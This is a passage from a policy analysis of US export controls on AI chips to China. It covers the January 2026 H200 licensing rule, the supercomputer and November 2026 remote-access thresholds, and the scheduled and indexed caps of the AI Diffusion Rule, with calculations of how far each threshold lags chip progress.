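| October 2023 | Dropped the link test, added performance density | TPP of 4,800, 2,400 and 1,600 |
| April 2024 | Revised licence exceptions | No change |
| December 2024 | Restricted high-bandwidth memory | No change |
| January 2025 | Issued the AI Diffusion Rule | No change |
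| April 2025 | Restricted the H20 by letter | Bandwidth limits, sent only to companies |
| January 2026 | Eased licence review for China | TPP of 21,000 and 6,500 GB/s, for review only |
| November 2026 | Restricted remote access | No change |

BIS has kept the promise for the controls as a whole. Since October 2023 it has never gone much more than ten months without revising them, counting smaller revisions such as the one published in April 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). But it has not kept to a yearly schedule for the thresholds that determine which chips need a licence. Those changed after one year and have now stayed the same for more than three, and the figure of 4,800 is over four years old.

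Raimondo had promised updates but not higher thresholds, and most of these changes tightened the controls. Morrison Foerster describes the whole period as a progressive expansion of the controls, "albeit in fits and starts". Only two actions loosened them. In May 2025 BIS announced it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, and in January 2026 it changed how it reviews licences for China.

### What the January 2026 rule raised

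The January 2026 rule left the licensing threshold at 4,800 TPP. The rule's new limits of 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes per second determine only which chips get case-by-case review. Like the 2002 increase, the new TPP limit closely follows the performance of an existing product, in this case AMD's MI325X, whose 20,800 TPP it exceeds by 1%.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed off some of the ways designers had avoided its earlier thresholds. Weakening one feature was enough to escape the 2022 rule, but now a chip that reaches either limit loses the easier review. BIS also defined memory bandwidth to include memory outside the chip's package. Any memory traffic that does not count towards the chip's links to other devices counts towards the memory-bandwidth limit of 6,500, so a designer cannot move it to a path that BIS does not measure.

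The volume cap is half of what US customers have received of the same product, so a chip sold only in China would have a cap of zero. This makes it hard to design a chip specially for China. The rule's summary also limits the easier review to chips already on sale in the United States in January 2026, but the amended regulation does not repeat that condition.

The cap also goes out of date, becoming stricter over time. It is based on all US shipments since the product's launch. As American customers move on to newer chips, that total stops growing, and so does the amount China may buy. BIS would then need another decision covering a newer generation to keep sales going.

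Chinese buyers must describe how they screen their customers, and the exporter must give BIS a list of any Chinese, Russian or other listed users who will have remote access to the chips. Without BIS's agreement, a buyer that rents out the chips may not share the weights (parameters) of a model trained on them with anyone not named in the application.

### How much of the gap did it close?

Raising the threshold from 4,800 to 21,000 multiplies it by 4.375, which is log₂ 4.375 = 2.13 doublings. That offsets 3.0 years of progress at Nvidia's doubling time of 1.43 years, or 4.9 years at the doubling time of 2.3 years in Epoch AI's older estimate, which leaves out the matrix circuits.

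The increase was close to what a sliding scale would have produced. If the threshold had started at 4,800 in October 2022 and doubled every 1.43 years, it would have reached about 23,400 by January 2026. For chips that qualify for the easier review, BIS also roughly restored the 2022 ratio between the threshold and the best chip's TPP. That ratio was 30% in October 2022 and 35% in January 2026, when the best chip available was AMD's MI355X.

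Del Sozzo and colleagues measure the change by comparing chips. They find a 23.6-fold gap between Nvidia's B300 and the H20, the best data-centre chip that Nvidia could sell to China before the change. The gap falls to 3.54-fold when the H200 replaces the H20.

Both figures depend on what one counts. A Chinese buyer could already get a TPP of about 4,700 in a gaming card, which would halve the first ratio, although such cards work poorly in large clusters. The study also considers only Nvidia's chips, while the rule covers AMD's faster MI325X too. And new American chips have widened the gap since then:

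| Best available chip | Compared with the H20 | With the H200 | With the MI325X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300, August 2025 | 23.6× | 3.5× | 2.7× |
| AMD MI355X, 2025 | 25× | 3.8× | 2.9× |
| AMD MI455X, July 2026 | 68× | 10× | 7.7× |

The MI455X has 2.7 times the TPP of the MI355X, or 1.4 doublings, so one new generation used up two thirds of the January increase in about six months. Part of that gain comes from faster arithmetic on short numbers. At 16 bits, the MI455X is twice as fast as the MI355X, which uses up a little under half of the increase. By either measure, a single increase can lose much of its effect when the next chip comes out.

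### Arguments over the change

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the rule in January by saying that controls "should evolve with changes in technology". This is an argument for the sliding scale, and the comparison with 2022 supports it. Someone who accepted a threshold at 30% of the best chip then has no obvious reason to reject one at 35% now. BIS also set itself an easier goal than Sullivan's, since a lead of any size would meet the first part of it. It wrote that the conditions should keep China's advanced computing from exceeding American capability or supply, and from taking factory capacity that American customers need.

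Supporters can also use an argument that computer companies made to Congress in the 1990s. The companies said that export revenue pays for the research that keeps American technology ahead, and that foreign competitors would take any market Americans had to leave. The sums were small then. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that licence applications for computer equipment, technology and software for China came to $35 million in the 2004 fiscal year. Nvidia's licensed sales to China reached almost 70 times that amount in a single quarter of 2026.

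However, the January rule is open to the objection GAO raised in 2000 and 2006. It does not say which military or intelligence tasks H200s make possible, or how close China is to making such chips itself. It bars sales to military users but does not assess what the chips can do. BIS did not have to provide such an assessment, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it change these rules without inviting public comment. The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's newest chip, but that does not make it weak, just as GAO told the Defense Department in 2006 that a machine does not become harmless when Americans replace it.

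Critics in Congress object mainly to who gets the chips. In November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power under the same 2018 act to publish licensing records that the government normally keeps confidential. According to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026), BIS approved sales to Alibaba and Tencent, although the Department of War lists both as Chinese military companies. The committee also accuses Nvidia of asking permission to sell through possible fronts for chip smuggling.

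How the government reached its decision is a further weakness. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the change followed a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi and months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who say Kessler pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. The dates in the House records also suggest the political decision came first, since the approvals begin in December 2025, a month before BIS published the rule.

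An official who decides each case can weigh evidence that no formula includes, such as a buyer's ties to the military. But with that discretion, the timing of a decision can depend on a summit or a lobbying campaign. Discretion led to almost four years of delay followed by a 27-fold increase in the 1990s, and to three years of refusal followed by a 4.4-fold increase since 2022.

### Licences, stockpiles and deliveries

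Companies applied to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS approved more than 879,000, or about a quarter. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) gives the largest approvals by buyer, from tables dated 11 May 2026:

| Buyer | Nvidia chips | AMD chips |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | |
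| DiDi | | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | |
| BYD | 4,000 | |

These add up to 572,000 chips, about two thirds of the total. Seven of the nine approvals are for exactly 75,000, which suggests that BIS used a standard maximum for each buyer and supplier.

If the approved chips are all H200s and MI325Xs, they have as much computing power as 879,000 to 1.15 million H100s, roughly the same as Colossus 2, even though each chip is well behind the best American one. The volume cap also limits how much BIS could have approved. To approve all 3.4 million under the January rule, it would have needed evidence that US customers had received the equivalent of 6.8 million of the same products, about a third of all the AI computing power that chip designers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

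BIS marked the sales in the May tables "Approved, not shipped". In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that more Chinese buyers had licences but deliveries were still negligible. The first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). By then Beijing was the obstacle, because it was deciding on imports case by case and wanted companies to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland. James put that allowance at up to 100,000 chips per company, more than the 75,000 Nvidia chips in the May records.

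In early November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Chinese import approval, according to two people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, as Morrison Foerster note, so BIS already counts these chips as exported.

The size of that stockpile is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips and systems of the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. If those sales covered 600,000 chips, the average price was $4,000, far too little for an H200. The hardware for SpaceXAI's first Colossus cost about $35,000 per chip, and at that price $2.4 billion would buy roughly 70,000 chips. Either Nvidia has not yet counted most of the stockpile as sold, or the two people overestimated it.

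On 17 November Colette Kress, who had become Nvidia's interim chief executive after Huang resigned the week before, said the company was no longer shipping these products to China and had no current plans to resume. She gave no reason. AsiaOne reports that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s in recent months, although BIS had approved 75,000 for each of the largest buyers. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, but they must go to the United States for testing, and the US government charges a 25% tariff when they arrive.

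The Chinese government says little in public about its import policy, but it wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology, even while they are short of computing power. For now, its import policy limits H200 sales more than the American threshold does.

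## Thresholds for whole clusters

A threshold on single chips doesn't limit how many chips a buyer connects. Nvidia's H20 has a TPP of 2,368 and its H100 has 15,832, so about seven H20s have the combined TPP of one H100. According to CSIS, one mistake of the 2022 rule was that BIS underestimated how far developers could get with large numbers of weaker chips, even if the method is inefficient.

In early 2025, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent wanted $16 billion of H20s, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank that favours tighter controls. At its estimate of $12,000 each, that is about 1.33 million chips. The order's aggregate TPP was 3.16 billion, almost equal to the 3.17 billion of Colossus, SpaceXAI's cluster of 200,000 H100s and H200s. The institute calls the order more than six times the size of Colossus because it compares only the number of chips. Colossus had $7 billion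 of hardware, so the threshold on single chips roughly doubled the price of that much TPP without limiting the amount.

Two US thresholds apply to total computing power. One is a 2022 definition of a supercomputer, and the other is the November 2026 limit on remote access.

### The supercomputer threshold

Even a fairly weak chip needs a licence for China if the seller knows that the buyer will use it in a supercomputer there. The definition, which the Institute for Progress quotes from the export regulations, covers a computing system that reaches either of these peak speeds within 41,600 cubic feet:

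- 100 petaflops at 64 bits;
- 200 petaflops at 32 bits.

A petaflop here means a thousand trillion operations per second. The volume equals that of 400 racks, each measuring 4 by 4 by 6.5 feet. The rule applies to chips that perform as few as 8 trillion operations per second, so it covers the H20, which the thresholds for single chips did not.

How many chips make a supercomputer depends on what counts as 32-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's chips have an ordinary kind, which keeps all 32 bits, and a much faster kind called TF32. In TF32, the Tensor Cores take in 32-bit numbers but round them to 19 bits before multiplying. The speeds in Nvidia's datasheets give these approximate numbers of chips:

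| Chip | 100 petaflops at 64 bits | 200 petaflops at ordinary 32 bits | 200 petaflops in TF32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,490 | 2,990 | 404 |
| H20 | 100,000 | 4,550 | 2,700 |
| B200 | 2,700 | 2,670 | 178 |
| B300 | 80,000 | 2,670 | 178 |

The 64-bit test is now a poor guide to AI performance. Nvidia cut back the B300's 64-bit circuits, so a cluster needs over 50 times as many B300s as H100s to reach 100 64-bit petaflops. Ordinary 32-bit speed rose only 12% from the H100 to the B300, while TPP rose 3.5-fold. If TF32 doesn't count as 32-bit, a company could fit about 2,660 B300s in the permitted volume and stay below the threshold, with six times the aggregate TPP of the largest H100 cluster that does so.

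If TF32 does count, the threshold tracks AI performance much more closely. All four chips run TF32 at half their 16-bit speed, so 200 petaflops in TF32 equals 400 petaflops at 16 bits, or an aggregate TPP of 400,000 teraflops × 16 bits = 6.4 million. Reaching the threshold takes fewer chips with each new generation, but the same amount of 16-bit computing power.

### Did Chinese clusters already exceed it?

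In April 2025 the Institute for Progress argued that three Chinese companies had very likely exceeded the cluster threshold with their order of H20 chips. The institute counts TF32 performance, which puts the threshold at about 2,700 H20s per cluster. To stay below it, the companies would have had to divide their order among at least 494 clusters. Companies rarely build many small clusters when they could build a large one, because large clusters train models more efficiently.

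The volume test would not have helped them. By the same analysis, 2,700 H20s fill 338 servers in 85 racks, which take up about 15,300 cubic feet including the aisles. The argument is weaker but still holds if we count only ordinary 32-bit speed. The order would then fill about 290 clusters of 4,550 chips, each taking up roughly 26,000 cubic feet.

The accusations against particular companies depend much more on TF32. Tencent published files that mention H20s in connection with its Hunyuan-Large model, although the instructions cover only fine-tuning, which means adjusting an already trained model. Training Hunyuan-Large took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations. A cluster of 2,700 H20s, each capable of up to 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, would need four to nine months, depending on how close the chips come to that speed. The Institute for Progress thinks so long a run is unlikely and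 infers that Tencent used a larger cluster. But 4,550 chips would need only two to five months, which is quite plausible.

DeepSeek, also accused of a likely breach, trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. Together, the chips reach 1,013 petaflops in TF32, five times the threshold, but only 137 petaflops in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which is below it.

A company could also spread its machines out. Read literally, the definition covers a cluster only if 200 petaflops of it sit within 41,600 cubic feet, however large the whole cluster is. With racks seven feet high, that volume takes up about 550 square metres of floor. The 2,700 H20s that could stand there under that limit cost $32 million, so extra floor space would add little to the total cost.

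Shortly after the article appeared, Nvidia disclosed the government's new licence requirement for the H20. The Institute for Progress took this to confirm that the exports broke the supercomputer rule. The requirement applied to the chip itself, so the government no longer had to show what kind of cluster each H20 would join.

### From buying chips to renting them

The supercomputer rule applies only to machines in China, Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo. A Chinese company could instead rent chips in Malaysia, for example, and use them over the internet. The law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) notes that BIS said in 2009 and again in 2014 that its regulations did not cover supplying computing capacity through the cloud. By 2026 cloud access had become "a path of least resistance" around the chip controls,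 according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*.

The House passed a bill on 12 January 2026 that would give BIS power over remote access itself, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). The November rule instead controls the chips. Anyone who exports or transfers a covered chip needs a licence if they know that it will go into a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country such as China. Because the rule depends on an export or a transfer abroad, it doesn't obviously reach a data centre in the United States that rents to Chinese customers.

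The control also applies if a data centre changes its customers later. Morrison Foerster note that whoever holds the chips must then get a licence, even if they took no part in the original export. Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or stop.

The Bureau of Industry and Security says the threshold is meant to restrict computing power at a level sufficient to train or run advanced models. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), gives a different aim, which is to stop companies from using remote access to get around the controls on physical shipments. Treating rental like shipment would put the threshold near zero, because shipping even one H100 to China requires a licence. A threshold based on what advanced models need could be much higher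 than 12 million, and would change as the models do.

### What 12 million TPP buys

A data centre can provide up to 757 H100s to Chinese customers without a licence, because the threshold is 12,000,000 TPP and each H100 has a TPP of 15,832. The rescinded AI Diffusion Rule was more generous and would have treated 26.9 million TPP a year to one buyer, or about 1,700 H100s, as low-risk, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*.

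Each newer chip uses up much more of the allowance. The table shows the largest number of each chip that fits within it, with their combined dense speed in petaflops.

| Chip | Chips allowed | 16-bit speed | 8-bit speed | 4-bit speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100, H200, H800 | 757 | 750 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Nvidia B200 | 333 | 750 | 1,500 | 3,000 |
| Nvidia B300 | 214 | 480 | 960 | 3,000 |
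| Nvidia Rubin | 85 | 340 | 1,490 | 2,980 |
| AMD MI455X | 74 | 370 | 1,490 | 2,980 |

The older Nvidia chips in the first row have no 4-bit arithmetic, so the table repeats their 8-bit speed. Nvidia sells Rubin chips in racks of 72. One rack has an aggregate TPP of 10.1 million, which is below the threshold, but two racks exceed it.

A customer who trains in 16-bit numbers gets less than half as much computing power from 85 Rubins as from 757 H100s, although the two groups have almost identical aggregate TPP. BIS counts a Rubin at its 4-bit or 8-bit speed, so part of the customer's allowance goes to speed that 16-bit training can't use. The same is true of a B300 even in 8-bit training, because BIS counts it at its 4-bit speed.

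Under the threshold, older chips are thus the better choice for some kinds of work. The threshold also doesn't account for memory. 757 H200s can move about 3,600 terabytes per second to and from memory, roughly twice as much as 85 Rubins. A Chinese customer who wants to run models quickly for a few users at a time would do better with the H200s, though they would need more space and electricity.

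The H20 would offer still more memory bandwidth for its TPP, and may not need a licence under this rule. As Morrison Foerster describe it, the control covers chips that fall under 3A090, so the limit on totals misses any chip that the single-chip limits miss, including the H20. A data centre outside China could therefore fill up with H20s for Chinese customers and remain outside the new control.

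### Compared with the largest data centre

The threshold applies to what a data centre provides to certain customers, not to the whole site. Still, comparing it with the largest sites shows how small an amount of computing BIS now considers significant:

| Date | Site | Aggregate TPP | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | Summit | 55 million | 4.6 |
| March 2025 | Colossus | 3.2 billion | 264 |
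| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | 17.6 billion | 1,470 |
| June 2029 | Largest site, if growth continues at 3.3 times a year | 630 billion | 53,000 |

The Colossus 2 figure uses Epoch AI's H100-equivalents, and counting each chip at its highest TPP would raise it by almost a third. The projection multiplies the figure by 3.3³, or about 36. The projection may be too high if a shortage of power slows construction, but even if computing power grew 2.3 times a year, the low end of Epoch AI's range, the largest site in 2029 would have about 18,000 times the threshold.

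BIS set its single-chip threshold at a TPP of 4,800, which was 30% of the best chip's in October 2022. It set the cluster threshold at less than 0.1% of the largest data centre's TPP, a level that a government laboratory had passed several years before ChatGPT. The cluster threshold was never close to the largest sites, so their growth is little help in predicting when it will become outdated.

Falling prices matter more, because they will let more and more ordinary customers, such as a Chinese bank's overseas branch or a game studio, afford enough computing power to need a licence. The hardware for Colossus cost roughly $35,000 per chip, and at that price 758 H100s come to about $27 million. If speed per dollar doubles every 1.7 to 2 years, the same computing power will cost $8 million to $9 million three years later.

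The threshold also looks low compared with China's own data centres. Huawei's site at Horinger, which uses Chinese chips, has computing power about 100 times the threshold. BIS approved the sale of 75,000 Nvidia chips to ByteDance, also about 100 times the threshold if they are H200s. Refusing a Chinese company another 800 H100s abroad would hardly affect the company. But the threshold also brings much larger installations under review. DayOne Nusajaya in Malaysia had 280,000 H100-equivalents in January 2026, and would need a licence if it provided 0.3% of them to Chinese customers.

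### Training DeepSeek-V3 below the threshold

If the aim is to keep Chinese companies from training advanced models, the threshold has to be low enough to stop them. DeepSeek-V3, which appeared in December 2024, is a good test because its developer published the computing time: 2.788 million H800 hours. The H800 has the same TPP as the H100. With 758 of them, which is within one chip of the threshold, the run would take

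2,788,000 ÷ 758 = 3,678 hours, or about 153 days.

DeepSeek trained the model in 57 days on its own 2,048 H800s. A company willing to wait five months instead of two could therefore train it on rented chips without anyone needing a licence. DeepSeek's figure leaves out earlier research and failed experiments, so developing such a model from scratch would take longer, though a company that copied the published method could skip some of that work.

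The type of chip matters here too. DeepSeek did most of V3's arithmetic with 8-bit numbers. If newer chips ran as close to their peak speeds as the H800s did, 85 Rubins would also take about five months, but 214 B300s would take about eight.

A cluster at the threshold would need about four years to do a job that occupied all of Colossus 2 for one day. So the limit allows a customer with enough time to train a model that was good by 2024 standards, but it rules out the largest training runs of 2026, at least in one data centre.

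It does less to restrict the running of finished models, which BIS also wants to control. In theory, an H100 serving many users at once can produce about 14,000 tokens a second with a model of 70 billion 8-bit parameters. At a tenth of that rate, 757 H100s would still produce more than a million tokens a second, enough to give about 20,000 users 50 each. An intelligence agency could use such a system to search documents or look for software flaws on a large scale.

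### Splitting the work among data centres

A Chinese company could get 7,000 H100s by renting 700 from each of ten operators. The rule partly addresses this by adding up computing power across "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities whose network connections let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. The firm suggests that operators with several sites check whether BIS would count them together, and consider separating the chips that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

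Data centres don't need to be linked to run models. Each request is independent, so ten data centres can handle ten times as many requests as one without exchanging anything except perhaps a copy of the model. The threshold therefore limits the size of each rental but not the total computing power rented for running models.

Training a model across several sites is harder than training it at one, but possible. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, which take up 1.3 terabytes at 16 bits each. A connection of 100 gigabits per second can transfer that in under two minutes. If each site trained separately for an hour and then exchanged results with the others, transfers would take a few per cent of the time, though merging results so rarely can make the training less effective. Three sites just below the threshold would together have more chips than DeepSeek used.

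Such sites would probably count as linked, since they work together on one task, but the customer may be the only one who knows that they do. Each operator sees only its own chips and some internet traffic, and the licence requirement depends on what the exporter or operator knows. BIS's definition of knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, so an operator can't rely on not asking. A customer could still make the connection hard to find by renting through different subsidiaries.

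Splitting becomes impractical for the largest models. Matching a cluster of 100,000 H100s would take 133 sites just below the threshold, and matching Colossus 2 would take almost 1,500.

The opposite problem arises when several customers share one building. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) refers to computing power supplied to "companies" in the rule's summary, but a few pages later describes the new control as covering supply to "an entity". Two unrelated Chinese companies with 400 H100s each would take a data centre over the threshold if BIS adds up all Chinese customers, but not if it counts each customer separately.

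### The exemption for recommender systems

The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show someone. The Bureau of Industry and Security mentions online retailers and social media companies as typical users and says these systems don't pose the same threat to national security.

The exemption spares a large and mostly harmless business, but it depends on what the customer does with the chips. ByteDance and Alibaba run recommender systems and also develop language models, and both kinds of work can use the same hardware. If a data centre provides 20,000 H100s for recommendations, moving 4% of them to language models would cross the threshold. The operator could not detect the change from the chip count or the electricity bill, so it would have to monitor the software or trust the customer.

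As the exempt part of a data centre grows, the share that a customer would need to divert shrinks. With 200,000 H100s, that share would be 0.4%. Growth therefore makes this exemption harder to police even if the threshold and customers' honesty stay the same.

### Reactions to the rule

BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as responding, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." BIS has the engineers who maintain the other thresholds, but it may need the approval of the bodies that wrote this one to keep it current.

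Morrison Foerster say BIS's rule makes "contestable" claims about whether past arrangements to serve Chinese companies from data centres abroad were legal under the earlier law. The answer matters to companies that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions.

China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures the day after BIS released the rule, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). By early December, SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers had delayed or cancelled since the rule, as AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports. At $35,000 per chip, that would buy about 360,000 H100s, or 470 times the threshold, though cloud contracts also include electricity and other costs.

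SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to train more of their models in China and run them abroad. The threshold encourages this because running models is easier to spread over many small sites than training them. The firm also estimates that over 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have already reached China, more than the IT power of any single data centre today. If that is right, the rule may move some training to chips that earlier controls failed to keep out.

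BIS can still change the threshold. It is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster names the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites as key issues for companies to raise.

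## Thresholds that rise on a schedule or follow an index

When officials must decide on each increase, they can leave a threshold unchanged for years, as they did with the computer limits of the 1990s. A rule can avoid this delay by listing future values in advance (a schedule) or by tying the threshold to something officials will measure later (an index). BIS used both methods in two rules it issued in the same week of January 2025.

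### A transistor limit for chip factories

Foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs, have to know whether a design reaches the TPP threshold, but customers can lie about performance, and contracts may bar foundries from studying the design files. The Bureau of Industry and Security therefore told foundries and packaging companies to presume that any logic chip made with a 16-nanometre process or finer is a controlled data-centre chip.

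A vetted designer can overcome the presumption by stating the chip's TPP and density. Otherwise, the foundry or an approved packaging company can package the chip and certify that the finished product is within the transistor limit. BIS set that limit below the 50 billion transistors used in its earlier warning sign because chips with fewer transistors could also reach the TPP threshold, and a customer could have several dies joined elsewhere.

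The certified count has to be below these limits:

| Exports completed in | With high-bandwidth memory | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 and 2026 | 30 billion | 30 billion |
| 2027 | 30 billion | 35 billion |
| 2028 | 30 billion | not stated |
| 2029 or later | 30 billion | 40 billion |

The rule lists no higher limit for 2028, so, taken literally, the limit for chips without high-bandwidth memory falls back to 30 billion that year. BIS probably meant the 35 billion limit to last until 2029, but the same wording appears in the explanation and the regulation.

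The limit rises from 30 billion in January 2025 to 40 billion in January 2029, which is 7.5% a year ((40 ÷ 30)^(1/4) = 1.075). At that rate it would double every 9.6 years.

Transistor counts in ordinary chips have grown faster than the limit. By Apple's own figures, its basic laptop chip went from 16 billion transistors in late 2020 (the M1) to 28 billion in spring 2024 (the M4), or about 17% a year. On that trend, such a chip would pass 40 billion in summer 2026, two and a half years before the limit reaches that number. Apple doesn't need the transistor test because it is one of 33 designers that BIS approved from the start, but a smaller company with a similar chip might. The foundry can also estimate the count by multiplying the die's area by the highest density its process allows, though BIS concedes that this may give far more transistors than the chip has.

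For AI chips, a rising limit goes in the wrong direction, because designers keep getting more TPP from each transistor. Scaling three Nvidia chips down to a TPP of 4,800 gives the number of transistors each design needs to reach the threshold:

| Chip | Transistors | Highest TPP | Transistors for a TPP of 4,800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 54 billion | 4,992 | 52 billion |
| H100 (2022) | 80 billion | 15,832 | 24 billion |
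| B300 (2025) | 208 billion | 56,000 | 18 billion |

The old figure of 50 billion transistors fits the A100 well. But a small AI chip as efficient as the H100 could reach a TPP of 4,800 and still stay under the 30 billion limit. BIS would have to lower the limit over time to catch such chips, but raise it to avoid restricting laptop chips. It chose to raise the limit only for chips without high-bandwidth memory, which are less useful for AI. That is sensible, but the limit for chips with such memory stays at 30 billion, which is already too high.

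The November 2026 rule seems to leave the schedule unchanged. In its summary, the Bureau of Industry and Security says it removed some ways to overcome the presumption for designers in places that need a licence for AI chips. Morrison Foerster adds that the remaining ways depend on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based. Neither lists a change to the transistor numbers, so the first increase should take effect on 1 January 2027.

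### The AI Diffusion Rule's caps

The other rule was the AI Diffusion Rule, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It let the United States and 18 close allies get chips fairly freely and kept the strict rules for China and other D:5 countries. Every other country faced limits on aggregate TPP, and only some of those limits changed over time.

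A data-centre company from the middle group could apply for "validated" status by accepting security conditions. It then had its own cap in each country where it had this status, which rose from 633 million TPP in early 2025 to 5.064 billion in 2027. BIS aimed to keep the cap about 12 months behind the cluster it expected the most advanced models to need. Dividing by the H100's TPP of 15,832 allows a comparison with Epoch AI's records for the largest data centre:

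| Quarter | Cap in H100-equivalents | Largest data centre | Cap as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 40,000 | 200,000 | 20% |
| Q2 2025 | 60,000 | 300,000 | 20% |
| Q4 2025 | 100,000 | 470,000 | 21% |
| Q1 2026 | 120,000 | 690,000 | 17% |
| Q2 2026 | 170,000 | 1,112,000 | 15% |
| Q4 2026 | 270,000 | 1,112,000 | 24% |

This was a good forecast. The cap grew eightfold in two years, or by a factor of 2.8 a year, while the world's stock of AI computing power grew by a factor of 2.6 to 3.3 a year. The cap would have stayed between 15% and 24% of the largest site's computing power. The largest sites had passed each value of the cap a little over a year earlier, close to the lag BIS wanted, although a company may not use a whole data centre to train one model.

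The schedule ended with a cap of 320,000 H100-equivalents throughout 2027. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, BIS set no caps for later years because security needs, geopolitics and the industry were changing. BIS planned to review the caps every year with the Departments of State, Energy and Defense. Epoch AI expects the largest site, Meta's Hyperion, to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2028. If BIS's review had come late, the cap would have remained at 320,000, less than 9% of Hyperion's capacity.

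Companies without validated status shared a fixed national cap of 790 million TPP in total for 2025 to 2027. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) described this as 50,000 advanced GPUs, or 100,000 for governments that signed a security arrangement. The same TPP would cover only about 5,600 of Nvidia's Rubin chips. TrendForce, a market research firm, reports a warning from CSIS that better hardware could effectively shrink such caps. The national cap does shrink as a share of the world's AI computing power. It equalled 0.25% at the end of 2025 and would equal 0.04% two years later if the world total grew 2.6-fold a year.

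The small-order allowance of 26.9 million TPP a year was also fixed, so it would cover about 1,700 H100s but only 192 Rubins. The allowance reset each January, so a buyer could add more chips every year, up to the same TPP limit.

BIS set percentage limits for cloud companies from the United States and its close allies. A company with the widest kind of validated status could place at most 25% of its AI computing power outside the allied group, and at most 7% in any one country outside the group. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. These limits worked as an index because they rose with a company's total computing power. A company with a million H100-equivalents could put 70,000 in Malaysia, for example, and 140,000 if it doubled its total. BIS didn't have to forecast growth in computing power, and a company that wanted to build more abroad had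 a reason to build more at home.

### A threshold that follows open models

The AI Diffusion Rule also required companies to get a licence to export the weights of a model trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, unless the weights were already published. BIS treated the number of training operations as a reasonable proxy for a model's capability.

The faster clusters grow, the faster a fixed threshold of this kind becomes outdated. 100,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed would take 29 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. Colossus 2 would take less than three days.

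BIS therefore added an exception. It did not control a closed model trained with fewer operations than someone would need to match the best published model on widely used benchmarks. If that number is *C*, the threshold becomes

the larger of 10²⁶ and *C*.

If *C* were 4 × 10²⁶ operations, a company could export the weights of a closed model trained with 3 × 10²⁶, because anyone could download a better one. The allowance for modifying a published model would also scale with *C*. A company could add training worth up to 25% of *C*, here 10²⁶ operations, without needing a licence for the result.

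No published model had reached 10²⁶ operations when the rule came out, according to BIS and to Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND in ChinaTalk's *AI Diffusion Export Controls*. The index was intended for later use.

It would have been hard to apply, because nobody can look up *C*. *C* is the amount of computing someone would need to reach a certain level of performance, which depends on the training method. If researchers found a method that needed half as many operations, *C* would halve even though the published model was as good as before, and a closed model at 3 × 10²⁶ operations would need a licence again. BIS's explanation describes a simpler test, which exempts any closed model less powerful than the best open one, but the regulation translates this into a count of operations.

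An exporter could make the judgment itself, or rely on BIS or on a technical opinion from the Department of Energy and the government's AI Safety Institute. Whoever made the judgment would have had to choose the benchmarks and decide how to combine them. The index also gave foreign developers some control over an American threshold. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* calls China the most prolific contributor to open-source AI, so a Chinese company could have raised *C* by publishing a better model. Allowing this is reasonable if the aim is to withhold only what others can't already get. The proposed rolling technical threshold applies the same idea to chips.

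### Why the government dropped the rule

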